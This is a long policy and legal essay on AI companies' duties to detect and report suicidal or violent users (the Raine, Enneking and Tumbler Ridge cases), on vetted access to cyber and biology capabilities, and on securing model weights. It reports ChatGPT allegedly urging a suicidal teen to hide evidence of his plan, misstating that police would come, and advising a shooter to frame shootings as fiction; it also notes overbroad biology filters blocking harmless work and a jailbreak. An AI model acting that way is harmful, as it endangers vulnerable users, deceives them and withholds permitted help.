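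A company can take one of these measures without the others. It might scan for signs of suicide and respond only by changing how its chatbot answers. Or it might ban a user who seems violent and tell nobody, as OpenAI did eight months before a school shooting in Canada. The right combination depends on whether users are likely to harm themselves or other people. Suicidal users are far more common, and they usually have more to lose if the company cuts them off or calls the police.

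### Two suicides

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and killed himself on April 11, 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August. Their lawyers, Edelson PC, later filed a *First Amended Complaint* that mostly attacks the product's design but also describes what OpenAI's software recorded. The moderation system, which scores messages and images for harmful content, flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. The flags rose from two or three a week in December to over 20 a week by April.

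The complaint alleges that OpenAI's software never stopped any of these conversations, although ChatGPT refused requests for copyrighted text. When the boy wrote that he wanted to leave evidence of his plan where someone would find it and stop him, ChatGPT urged him not to leave it there.

If a flag from the deployer's own system counts as notice, OpenAI had notice hundreds of times. A single message scored at 55% risk of self-harm is weak evidence, but a steady rise in scores over four months in one teenager's account is much stronger. The system apparently did not combine scores across messages. It gave the last photograph he uploaded, hours before his death, a 0% risk of self-harm. That score lacked the context available to ChatGPT, whose reply openly discussed his plan.

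OpenAI answered in November 2025 that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and had not caused his death. It pointed out that he had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used the product, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). That history seriously weakens the parents' case on causation. The referrals help OpenAI less, because they also suggest that the software repeatedly detected the danger but could do nothing more about it.

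In the second case, Joshua Enneking killed himself in August 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Tech Justice Law's *Enneking v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*, a summary by the group representing his mother, alleges that the chatbot had told him that comprehensive details of an imminent plan would bring the police. It alleges that he spent hours supplying those details on the day he died, and that nobody came. The lawyers say that no system of human review existed.

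In 2025, OpenAI had people review some conversations, mainly those about harming others. CADE Project's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action* explains that, for privacy reasons, OpenAI did not automatically refer self-harm cases to the police. If ChatGPT told Enneking otherwise, it misdescribed OpenAI's policy to a man who was relying on it.

Under the common law rule for broken promises of this kind, someone with no duty to rescue a stranger can acquire one by undertaking to help, if the stranger relies on that offer and comes to harm. OpenAI could reply that no employee undertook anything, and the claims Tech Justice Law lists are for aiding suicide, defective design and failure to warn. Whatever the courts decide, the case supports a modest duty that would be easy for a deployer to meet. A chatbot should describe accurately what will happen when a user reports an emergency,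 including the possibility that no human will read the report.

Both cases are now part of one proceeding in San Francisco (Superior Court of California, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026), which covers twelve suits (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). The families were still litigating there at the start of December 2026 (KQED, *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*), and no jury appears to have heard either case.

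### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and shot herself.

OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT the previous June. Its vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. After an automated system detected the account, staff reviewed whether it broke OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. They closed the account but did not call the police, because they had not identified "credible and imminent planning". She opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the authorities released her name.

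The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026) reports that about a dozen OpenAI employees reviewed the account and some recommended reporting it, but their leaders overruled them. *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026) reports the plaintiffs' claim that two of the reviewers thought the user posed a credible threat of serious physical harm. If these reports are right, OpenAI detected the threat but failed to report it.

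In April, Sam Altman wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement". Seven families sued OpenAI within days. NPR's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026) reports that their suits allege that OpenAI should have reported the shooter and that the chatbot was a defective product, built to elaborate on violent thoughts instead of challenging them. In September, school staff and students who were at the shooting filed 30 more suits (Chiang, 2026, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*). The province sued later that month over the failure to notify the authorities (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

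OpenAI first argued that the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits belonged in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are. In *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, Weichel (2026) quotes the company's view that local courts are best placed to judge local policing, mental-health care and gun regulation. The families prefer California, partly because British Columbia's wrongful-death rules could leave some of them with very little compensation. On November 18, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss all 41 suits, arguing that it had no duty to warn the police and that the First Amendment protects conversations with a chatbot.

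The judge has not ruled on that request, but on December 3 she ordered the chat logs to be released five days later, except for material on weapons and explosives. The logs should help show whether OpenAI's assessment of the account in June 2025 was reasonable. According to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), the judge said a central issue was how ChatGPT responded to someone who "identified herself as a minor struggling with mental health issues". So the same user showed signs of being both vulnerable and dangerous. A team that looks only for violence might ban such a person without noticing her distress or trying to get her help.

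OpenAI has since allowed its staff to refer a user to the police even if the conversation doesn't mention a target, a means and a time. Mental-health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would report the June account today under the new criteria. She also promised a direct line to the Canadian police and better detection of banned users who come back.

In her letter, written 16 days after the shooting, she dated the work on the new criteria to "several months ago", so OpenAI was probably already revising its threshold while Van Rootselaar was using her second account. The letter does not mention any new review of people banned under the old threshold. That would be an obvious step whenever a company loosens its criteria, since the list of banned people is short and reviewers have already found something alarming about each of them.

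Nobody can say what the police would have done with a report in June. They might have visited, found no crime and left, or they might have asked about guns in the house. But banning her without reporting her was a poor compromise. The ban kept her off the service only until she opened another account, and what she typed there was no longer linked to what OpenAI had learned about her.

### How common the signs are

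OpenAI published its first estimates in October 2025, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*. In a given week, about 0.15% of users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With a billion weekly users, that would be 1.5 million and 700,000 people, respectively. OpenAI made the estimates with its own software and cautioned that such rare conversations are hard to measure. A slightly looser definition could add hundreds of thousands of people to the totals.

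Much less is public about how often the software is right. According to OpenAI's documentation, as quoted in the *Raine* complaint, the company's moderation tool is up to 99.8% accurate for self-harm content. But accuracy is a misleading measure for anything rare, because if 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning, a program that never flags anybody is right about 99.85% of users.

Long conversations are harder to handle than single messages. According to the complaint, GPT-4o scored 100% on handling requests for self-harm instructions when OpenAI tested it with single questions, but 73.5% in later tests with several rounds of dialogue. Those tests measured the chatbot's answers rather than its ability to identify people at risk, but a detection system that scores each message separately has the same weakness. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says that ChatGPT has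 become better at recognising warning signs that build up within a long conversation or across several, but gives no error rates.

Outside research suggests that cases of intermediate risk are the hardest to handle. McBain and colleagues (2025), a team at RAND, had clinicians rate how risky 30 questions about suicide would be to answer, then asked three leading chatbots each question 100 times. The chatbots handled the safest and most dangerous questions much as the clinicians would have, but were inconsistent on those in between. Experts also disagree about such cases. When OpenAI asked clinicians to judge its models' replies in sensitive conversations, any two clinicians agreed only about three-quarters of the time.

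Detection also achieves little if nobody receives the warning. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests, ChatGPT's parental alerts on new accounts reached nobody.

### Why most alarms about violence are false

Planned violence is harder to detect than suicidal thinking because so few users plan any. Suppose one user in a million is planning an attack, and a classifier catches 99% of these people and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else, which would be an extraordinarily good result. Among a billion users, it would flag 990 of the 1,000 planners. It would also flag about a million other people, so only about one flag in 1,000 would be correct.

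Human review helps by discarding most of the false alarms. In the table, which uses invented error rates, general reviewers forward 90% of the real planners and 1% of the false alarms to specialists, who then confirm 90% of the planners and 5% of the false alarms they receive.

| Stage | Real planners flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are right | Planners missed so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
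| Classifier | 990 | 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| General reviewers | 891 | 10,000 | 8% | 109 |
| Specialists | 802 | 500 | 62% | 198 |

OpenAI describes a similar sequence, with software first, then trained reviewers, then a deeper investigation of a small number of cases. By the end, most of the people still under suspicion are planning something, but the reviewers have also dismissed almost 190 real planners whom the software had flagged. At ten minutes a flag, the first human review takes about 167,000 hours. If a million flags arrived every week, it would require more than 4,000 full-time staff.

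The table also makes screening look more accurate than it is likely to be, because it treats each stage's errors as independent. The reviewers read the same messages as the classifier, so both may mistake convincing crime fiction for a real plan, or miss a real plan presented as fiction. According to The Canadian Press, Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT advised Van Rootselaar to describe shootings as fictional or hypothetical.

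A warning from outside is more valuable because it rests on different evidence. Suppose acquaintances report 5% of the real planners to the company, while one in 100,000 other users is reported by mistake or out of malice. Only about one report in 200 would then be right. But among users the classifier has also flagged, about 50 real planners and 10 other people would be reported, so five in six reports would be right. OpenAI had both kinds of warning in *Doe v. OpenAI*, where it reinstated a man after a weapons flag and later heard from the woman he was stalking.

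Checking every report against earlier flags would therefore be informative and take little work, since in this example it produces about 60 cases instead of a million. It would still miss the 95% of planners whom nobody reports. A deployer can catch more planners by making reports easy to file and sending them to people who can see the account's safety history.

A much larger share of flags would be correct for self-harm. If 0.15% of a billion users show signs of suicidal planning, the same classifier would correctly flag about 1.5 million users and mistakenly flag another million, so 60% of its flags would be right before human review.

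However, a flag for suicidal planning does not reliably predict death. *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (Belsher et al., 2019) reviewed models that try to forecast suicide and found that usually no more than about 1% of the people the models rated as high-risk died by suicide. A deployer that sent police to everyone it flagged would send them to well over a million people a week, almost all of whom would have survived anyway.

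That is a reason to choose a gentler response, not to ignore the signs. Offering a helpline or dropping a flattering tone does little harm if the user turns out to be writing a novel, and the software can do both without waiting for a reviewer.

### The therapist's duty to protect

The plaintiffs in the Tumbler Ridge cases rely on a California rule about therapists. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a Berkeley student, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. The campus police detained Poddar at the psychologist's request but released him because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her two months later.

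In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who determines, or by professional standards should have determined, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. This could include warning the victim or calling the police. The duty requires a special relationship, which the court found between therapist and patient. The legislature later limited the duty to serious threats against a reasonably identifiable victim, and let therapists satisfy it by making reasonable efforts to warn both the victim and the police.

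Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, argues that OpenAI had a similar duty because ChatGPT acted as a kind of therapist for Van Rootselaar, McIntyre reports. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist.

That reply has some support in California law. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the same court held that pastors counselling a suicidal young man had no duty to refer him to a psychiatrist, partly because such a duty could discourage people from offering informal help. A chatbot that comforts millions of lonely people seems closer to the pastors than to the psychologist.

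The comparison with the psychologist is stronger once a person has reviewed the account. If the plaintiffs are right, trained reviewers read one user's messages and concluded that she was dangerous, which is the judgement that gave rise to the duty in *Tarasoff*. A court could limit the duty to cases where reviewers had reached that conclusion. OpenAI would then have no such duty regarding the billion users whom no employee has assessed, and the lack of a licence would matter less.

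The requirement of an identifiable victim may be a bigger obstacle. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), officials released a young offender who had threatened to kill some child in his neighbourhood, and he killed one within a day. The California court found no duty to warn, because he had not threatened a specific child. If Van Rootselaar wrote about shootings in general and never about her school or her family, even a therapist might not have been liable for staying silent. OpenAI's new criteria are stricter than the law on this point, since they don't require a user to have named a target.

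*Tarasoff* is even less help to the families of people who kill themselves. In *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978), a California appeals court declined to require psychiatrists to warn relatives that a patient might be suicidal. It gave weight to the patient's confidentiality and reasoned that the *Tarasoff* duty exists to protect others from violence. A psychiatrist must still treat the patient with reasonable care. The equivalent for a chatbot would be a duty of care in how it responds, which is mostly what *Raine* concerns.

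### Extreme risk protection orders

In more than 20 states, a judge can respond to warning signs by issuing an extreme risk protection order, often called a red-flag order, which temporarily bars a person from having guns even if they haven't committed a crime. The police can ask for an order, and in most of these states the family can too.

A judge can first issue an emergency order, typically for two or three weeks, after hearing only from the people who asked for it. Before issuing a longer order, usually for up to a year, the court must notify the person and hold a hearing where he can give evidence and question the claims against him. Many states require clear and convincing evidence at this hearing. The longer order expires unless someone applies to renew it, and he can ask the court to end it early.

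Swanson and colleagues (2017) estimated that Connecticut's law prevented one suicide for every 10 to 20 times the police removed someone's guns. Swanson's team later studied about 4,600 people in four states and reached a similar estimate of roughly one for every 17 gun-removal orders.

Researchers can't observe prevented suicides, so they estimate the number from the suicides that occur. Suppose orders remove guns from 1,000 people, and 10 of them later kill themselves by methods that are fatal in 10% of attempts. That implies about 100 attempts. If half of the people who made those attempts would otherwise have used a gun, which is fatal about 90% of the time, 45 of them would have died, along with 5 of the other half. There would have been 50 deaths instead of 10, so the orders prevented 40, or one for every 25 people whose guns were removed.

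The result depends heavily on the assumed share of people who would have used a gun, and the studies had no comparison group of similar people who kept their guns. Still, the people who receive these orders are at very high risk, so an effect of roughly this size is believable.

Mistaken restrictions are more acceptable when they affect few people, are temporary and can be challenged. For each death that gun-removal orders prevent, 9 to 19 other people lose their guns. Many people would accept that trade because the loss is temporary and each person gets a hearing. A violence classifier that is right once in 1,000 flags will wrongly identify about 999 people for every real planner it finds, and most of those planners may never carry out an attack. That error rate could justify a quick check by a reviewer but not a ban.

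Suspending an account will usually do less to prevent a death than taking away a gun, because the user can open another account or switch to a different chatbot. The procedure is more useful to copy than the ban itself. A deployer with strong evidence could suspend an account, or just the features that raise concern, for two weeks while specialists investigate. To extend the restriction, the deployer would have to give the user its reasons and a chance to respond, and leave the decision to someone who took no part in the first one.

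OpenAI already reviews appeals against its bans, but the company is judging its own decisions. It also aims for an immediate ban once it finds a serious offence, and its published account doesn't mention an expiry date. A fixed term would do little harm to safety if reviewers had to look at the account again before restoring it. (Telling the user the reasons could occasionally endanger whoever reported him, so the deployer should be able to withhold that person's name.)

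The two procedures can also work together. A deployer can't search a house or take away a gun, but in a state with a red-flag law it can report a user to the police, who can ask a judge to order his guns removed. The judge can hear from the user before issuing a lasting order. This process is a better reason to report a dangerous user than the hope that police will charge him with a crime.

### Privacy, mistakes and confiding

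Any duty to look for warning signs takes away some privacy, even from people the software never flags. The loss is greater when an employee reads the conversation, as happens to a million innocent users in the example above. OpenAI says its reviewers have limited access and work under confidentiality rules. Under its policy on government requests (OpenAI, 2026), it gives data to governments only in response to valid legal process or when it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury.

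The law protects these conversations less than many users probably assume. OpenAI tried to keep Van Rootselaar's logs sealed under the Stored Communications Act, a federal law against disclosing users' electronic messages, but the judge found that it had not shown that the Act covers ChatGPT. Conversations with a therapist are privileged, with exceptions for danger, but someone who confides in a chatbot can't count on that privilege or on the Act. OpenAI is also fighting an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner to produce documents about the shooting, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

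A mistaken report to the police is worse than a mistaken ban. The table still includes 500 innocent people after two rounds of review, and officers who arrive expecting a would-be mass shooter may frighten or hurt them. A police visit can also go badly for a suicidal person, who may be holding a weapon or may feel betrayed. OpenAI's policy of not automatically reporting self-harm therefore seems right as a default. It is harder to defend when the user has described a plan for that night and asked for someone to come, as Enneking allegedly did.

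The least intrusive way to alert someone that a user may be at risk is to let the user choose that person in advance. OpenAI announced in April 2026 that adults would soon be able to name a trusted contact for it to notify if the user might need more support. After a false alarm, the user would get an awkward call from someone they chose rather than a visit from the police. But an optional feature protects only those who turn it on, and the loneliest users may have nobody to name. Asking every adult once to name a contact, when they open an account or first mention suicide, would reach more people than a setting they have to find.

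Fear of being reported could also stop people from confiding at all. The best evidence comes from therapy. *Doing Their Duty* (Edwards, 2014) compared states before and after they adopted duties like the one in *Tarasoff*, and found that a mandatory duty to warn was associated with about 5% more homicides. Patients may have hidden their violent thoughts, or therapists may have avoided treating them. The size of the effect is hard to believe, because it would mean that about one homicide in 20 resulted from a change in somebody's therapy. States that adopted the duty may have differed in other ways. But the mechanism is plausible, and the study found no sign that mandatory duties reduced homicides.

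The loss could be larger with a chatbot, since some people use one so that no other person will know. Those who still want to talk could switch to an open-weight model on their own computer, where nobody would notice a crisis. Eric Goldman, a law professor quoted by NPR, worries that strict rules would make chatbots less useful to the people who need them most.

A narrow, well-publicised rule for when AI companies report users would give many people less reason to hide what they feel. Users should know that talking about despair, anger or violent fantasies will not bring the police, but that a credible threat to someone's life might. Anyone who wanted help would also know whether the chatbot could send it. Some dangerous people would read the rule and keep quiet, although they can already guess that a company might report them.

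## Restricting dangerous capabilities and securing model weights

A deployer that watches for warning signs gives people access first and reacts later. For help with breaking into computer systems or working with dangerous viruses, Anthropic and OpenAI now require users to prove who they are and explain why they need the help before they get it. These checks work only while the company controls the model. A thief who copies the weights can bypass all of them, and if another developer publishes an equally capable model, people can use that one instead.

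### What anyone can use

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model offered under two names. Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is generally available, while Mythos is for approved applicants.

Fable's safeguards are classifiers that screen requests. According to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026), they block penetration testing (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), writing code that exploits a flaw, and most biology research tasks. Less capable models answer the blocked requests, with Opus 4.8 handling cybersecurity and Opus 5 handling biology. A user whose harmless request is blocked by mistake therefore gets a somewhat worse answer instead of none. Anyone can still use the public models to review code and patch known flaws.

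Anthropic's first biology filters for Fable 5 were far too broad. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says the company started with a very broad classifier because waiting for a precise one would have delayed the model by weeks or months. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. In early tests, Fable 5.2 then blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1. Anthropic says the newer safeguards are just as robust, which would mean that more than half of what Fable 5.1 blocked was harmless.

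### Who gets the rest

People whose security work sets off the filters can apply to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which has three tiers.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
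| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

An individual shows a government photo ID, may have to take a live selfie, and describes the work. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says the contractor Persona, which also checks ages for OpenAI, holds the images. An organisation supplies its registration details and attests to its security controls.

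A company's own red team, whose job is to attack the company's systems, must show more: that the company runs a serious security programme and that the team has relevant certificates or past work. It must also confirm that somebody with authority over the target approves each test in advance. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applicants for the top tier. No tier permits extortion, election interference or the mass destruction of data.

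Under an October version of its rules, Anthropic may turn down an organisation if defence is not the organisation's main business, if Anthropic cannot confirm who it is, or if the law where it operates might force it to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers, because they might pass the capabilities on.

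Approved firms need separate permission to use the model for clients. In the main arrangement, the firm's staff do the work and give the client a finished report. The client never prompts the model or sees its raw output. This deals with the problem that straw buyers pose in gun law.

Anthropic can also restrict what a model is used for instead of who can use it. Enterprise customers outside the verification programme can use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws and tracks whether anyone has fixed them.

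The tiers grew partly out of Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview, an earlier model, to a group of launch partners and over 40 other organisations so that they could find flaws in important software before attackers did. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June. The company then added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare. It estimated that for most of these partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Glasswing members are moving into the top tier without a new review for current models.

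OpenAI has a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber. It began in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added tiers for people willing to do more to prove they are defenders, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. OpenAI's terms for companies allow only defensive and authorised security work by the customer's own staff, and prohibit sharing or reselling access.

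For biology, the companies look more closely at the institution. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is open only to organisations, and the research must fit their mission. OpenAI asks applicants to confirm that they have channels for reporting misconduct, controls against dishonest insiders, and a named person who oversees access. It has a separate route to GPT-Rosalind for customers who need its most capable biology models. Under OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, approved institutions get more detailed answers on dual-use topics, where research could help or harm, but the model still refuses to help with weapons.

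The checks on insiders matter because people with good credentials can still intend harm. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at a US Army laboratory, mailed the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. He would have passed almost any test of identity, training and institutional purpose.

### Monitoring and withdrawing access

Supervision continues after a customer is approved. Anthropic's programme requires the company to retain customers' data, with an exception for some organisations, and people review what its software flags. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the company keeps even ordinary Fable users' data for 30 days by default. OpenAI's cyber customers must report suspected misuse immediately, and its biology customers must do so within 24 hours.

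Both companies can end access at their own discretion. Anthropic says it may narrow or withdraw access if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Customers who exceed their tier's user limit lose access in every workspace until they are back under the limit. OpenAI can suspend a customer without a refund, and a customer who breaks the terms must cover what OpenAI owes anyone harmed as a result. That clause doesn't stop the victim from suing OpenAI, and it is worth little if the customer is bankrupt.

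A government can also force a company to withdraw a model. On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received an order to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, presumably because it couldn't tell which users were foreign.

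Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company understood the reason for the directive to be a jailbreak, a way of getting around the model's safeguards. Anthropic argues that the flaws found with the technique were minor and that other public models could find them too. The company restored Fable 5 on July 1, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*. The order may have been a mistake, but it showed that a company can cut off hundreds of millions of people from a hosted model in an evening.

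### Purchase permits and background checks

A storage law keeps a gun with its owner but offers no way to decide which strangers should be able to get one, as vetted access to AI models requires. Laws on buying guns are a closer comparison. Federal law requires a licensed dealer to have each buyer checked against databases of people who may not own guns, such as those with felony convictions. Some states extend the check to private sales. Permit-to-purchase laws go further by requiring the buyer to first get a licence, usually from the police and often after giving fingerprints or taking a safety course.

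RAND has rated the evidence for each kind of law. The homicide ratings below come from the 2026 edition of its review, as summarised by Napoletano in We Are The Mighty. The suicide rating comes from RAND's *Growing Evidence About the Effects of Gun Policies Provides Needed Information* (2020), and The Trace (2024) reports the mass-shooting rating.

| Law | Outcome it may reduce | Rating |
|---|---|---|
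| Dealer background checks | Homicide | Moderate |
| Private-sale background checks | Homicide | Moderate |
| Purchase permits | Homicide, by gun and overall | Limited |
| Purchase permits | Adult suicide, by gun and overall | Limited |
| Purchase permits | Mass shootings | Limited |

All of these fall below "supportive", the grade that child-access prevention laws received for three outcomes, although RAND says the 2026 edition increased its confidence that permits may reduce homicides. County Health Rankings' *Firearm licensing laws* is more favourable and finds "strong evidence" that licensing reduces gun homicides and gun suicides. But it relies partly on lower death rates in states with permits, which could be due to other differences between the states.

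A low rating can mean that researchers have had little to study, since few states have adopted or repealed permit laws. The best-known studies cover Connecticut, which adopted a permit law in 1995, and Missouri, which repealed its law in 2007. There is also reason to expect modest effects, because a person who fails a check may be able to buy a gun from a private seller, borrow one from a friend or steal one.

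Background checks also find only what is in the database. Janet Delana's daughter passed hers at the Missouri gun shop. An identity check on an AI user has the same weakness, and there is no national list of people barred from advanced AI models. Anthropic and OpenAI make up for this by asking for positive evidence, such as a record of legitimate security work. Gun law has less room to require such evidence, because since *Bruen* a state can't make ordinary applicants for a carry permit show a special need to carry a gun. Vetted access, particularly for biology, is closer to the federal rules on dangerous pathogens, which require laboratories to register and the FBI to screen the people who handle the pathogens.

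Company-run access differs from all of these licences in two important ways. The company sets its own criteria, while a state agency has to follow published law. An applicant can also usually take the agency to court, whereas Anthropic's rules let rejected applicants try again after seven days but describe no outside appeal. These differences matter more as the tools become necessary for the job. A small security firm that can't get Mythos may lose clients to one that can.

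The second difference is that vetting gives the deployer information about each user, which makes a negligent-entrustment claim easier to bring. If an applicant's documents contradict each other and the deployer approves the application anyway, it has reason to know that something is wrong. A deployer that checks carefully and finds nothing has a good defence, because a supplier who was reasonably deceived isn't liable for negligent entrustment.

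### Stolen guns, cars and weights

Safe-storage law is a better guide than entrustment law to protecting model weights. Courts disagree about whether the owner of a stolen item is liable for harm the thief causes with it, and much of the case law involves cars left with the key inside.

In *Ross v. Hartman* (1943), somebody left a truck unlocked in a public alley in Washington, D.C., with the key in the ignition, violating a city ordinance. A thief drove off and ran someone over within two hours. A federal appeals court held the owner liable because the ordinance was meant to prevent that sort of accident. The California Supreme Court reached the opposite result in *Richards v. Stanley* (1954), reasoning that a car owner has no general duty to protect strangers from a thief's bad driving. Ten years later, in *Hergenrether v. East*, the same court allowed a claim over a heavy truck that workers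 had left overnight in a rough part of town, because theft was more likely there and an unskilled thief would find the truck hard to control.

The gun cases are just as mixed. In *Estate of Strever v. Cline* (1996), a group of boys took a pistol from an unlocked truck, and one of them was killed when it went off. Montana's Supreme Court said that gun owners have a duty to the public to store guns safely, but it did not hold the owner liable because the chain of events was not foreseeable enough. In *Jupin v. Kask* (2006), the highest court in Massachusetts let a claim proceed against a homeowner after her partner's son took a gun from the house and killed a police officer. She had given him free access to the house despite his history of violence.

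Courts seem to ask how likely the theft was and how likely the thief was to hurt someone. A developer of a dangerous model is in a worse position than most car owners on both questions. Criminals and foreign intelligence services have obvious reasons to want the weights, and a person who steals a restricted model probably wants to do what the restrictions prevent, whereas a joyrider only wants to drive the car. The developer would find it hard to argue that later misuse was unforeseeable.

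It is less clear what precautions the law should expect. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo and colleagues, describes 38 ways to attack a developer and five levels of security. The lowest level stops amateurs, and the highest is meant to withstand the most capable states when they make a theft a top priority. A typical child-access prevention law excuses a gun owner if a child gets the gun by breaking in, and a court might similarly excuse a developer with good security if a foreign intelligence service stole its model weights. The court would be much less likely to excuse a developer whose employees could walk out with the weights on a portable drive.

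Limiting how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights is a useful precaution. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had introduced early controls of this kind. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte if each parameter occupies one byte. If only 50 gigabytes a day can get out, a thief needs 20 days to copy the model, and the security team may notice in that time.

Some states require gun owners to report a theft promptly. A similar duty makes sense for model weights, so that software companies and governments could at least prepare for attacks. Prompt reporting matters because the owner of a stolen gun eventually finds it missing, whereas a developer still has its weights after someone copies them and may not notice the theft.

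### Publishing the weights

A developer that publishes weights makes the model available to everyone, including people whom any vetting programme would reject. Negligent entrustment applies poorly here because *Soto* limited claims over mass marketing. Section 308 of the Restatement doesn't help a plaintiff either, because it covers things under the defendant's control, and the developer no longer controls the copies once they are released.

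A developer that publishes a model's weights therefore has to take all its precautions before release. The most important is to test what the model can do after someone removes its refusals. A company that hosts its model can correct a mistake later, as Anthropic did by repeatedly adjusting Fable's filters, but a developer that discovers a dangerous capability after publishing the weights can only warn people.

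Even after a model's weights are published, its size partly limits who can run it. In October 2026 the French company Mistral published the weights of Large 4, which has a trillion parameters, according to The Next Web's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. Few people own a computer with enough memory to run a model that size, so most users would have to rent one. Cloud companies could question these customers, but a well-funded criminal group or a government could buy its own hardware.

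### How long a gate lasts

Under the averted-harm formula, an access restriction prevents little harm if the people it stops can get the same help elsewhere. Restricting a hosted model is therefore most useful before an open-weight model matches its capabilities.

In June 2026, Anthropic estimated that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they could release them without safeguards. Anthropic's partners had been using Mythos Preview since early April, so the restriction would have gained 8 to 14 months, ending between December 2026 and June 2027. The forecast came from a company with an interest in presenting its own model as advanced and dangerous. It also concerned rivals in general, some of which will restrict their models too.

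Amazon's Ergo, released with open weights on December 1, gives another measure of the gap. It passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test, against 85% for Claude Opus 5.5, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). China's Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on two coding tests, so the best open models probably trail Claude Opus 5.5 by less than 20 points. For comparison, Fable 5.2 beat Fable 5.1 by 14 and 17 points on two of the coding tests that Anthropic reports. These are different tests, and skill at ordinary coding is only a rough guide to skill at attacking computers. Still, a gap of one or two product releases suggests a lag of months, and three months to a year seems a reasonable guess.

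The most capable models also keep improving, so there may always be some capability worth restricting. Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of the known software flaws in one of Anthropic's tests, up from 78.3% for Mythos 5.1. But restricting any particular level of skill stops being useful once an open model reaches it.

The value of the delay depends on how people use it. Suppose Glasswing's partners have found 10,000 serious flaws and software companies can fix 1,000 a month. If an equally capable open model arrives after three months, attackers can look for the 7,000 flaws that remain. If it arrives after nine months, only 1,000 remain. Anthropic says the bottleneck is now checking, disclosing and patching flaws rather than finding them. Faster patching would thus do as much good as restricting access for longer, and the fixes would still protect software after the restriction ended.

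A lag of a few months gives less protection against an engineered virus than against a computer attack, because the human body can't be patched like software. A few months may be enough to improve the screening of orders for synthetic DNA, but developing and stockpiling vaccines takes far longer. The case for never publishing dangerous biological capabilities is therefore stronger.

### Proving what the model contributed

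A person injured by someone who used an open model may struggle to prove that the model helped. In the cases over the Florida State University and Tumbler Ridge shootings, OpenAI's servers held a record of what the user asked and what ChatGPT answered, and police or a court could demand it. If an attacker runs a model on his own computer, the only record may be on that computer, and he can delete it or never keep one.

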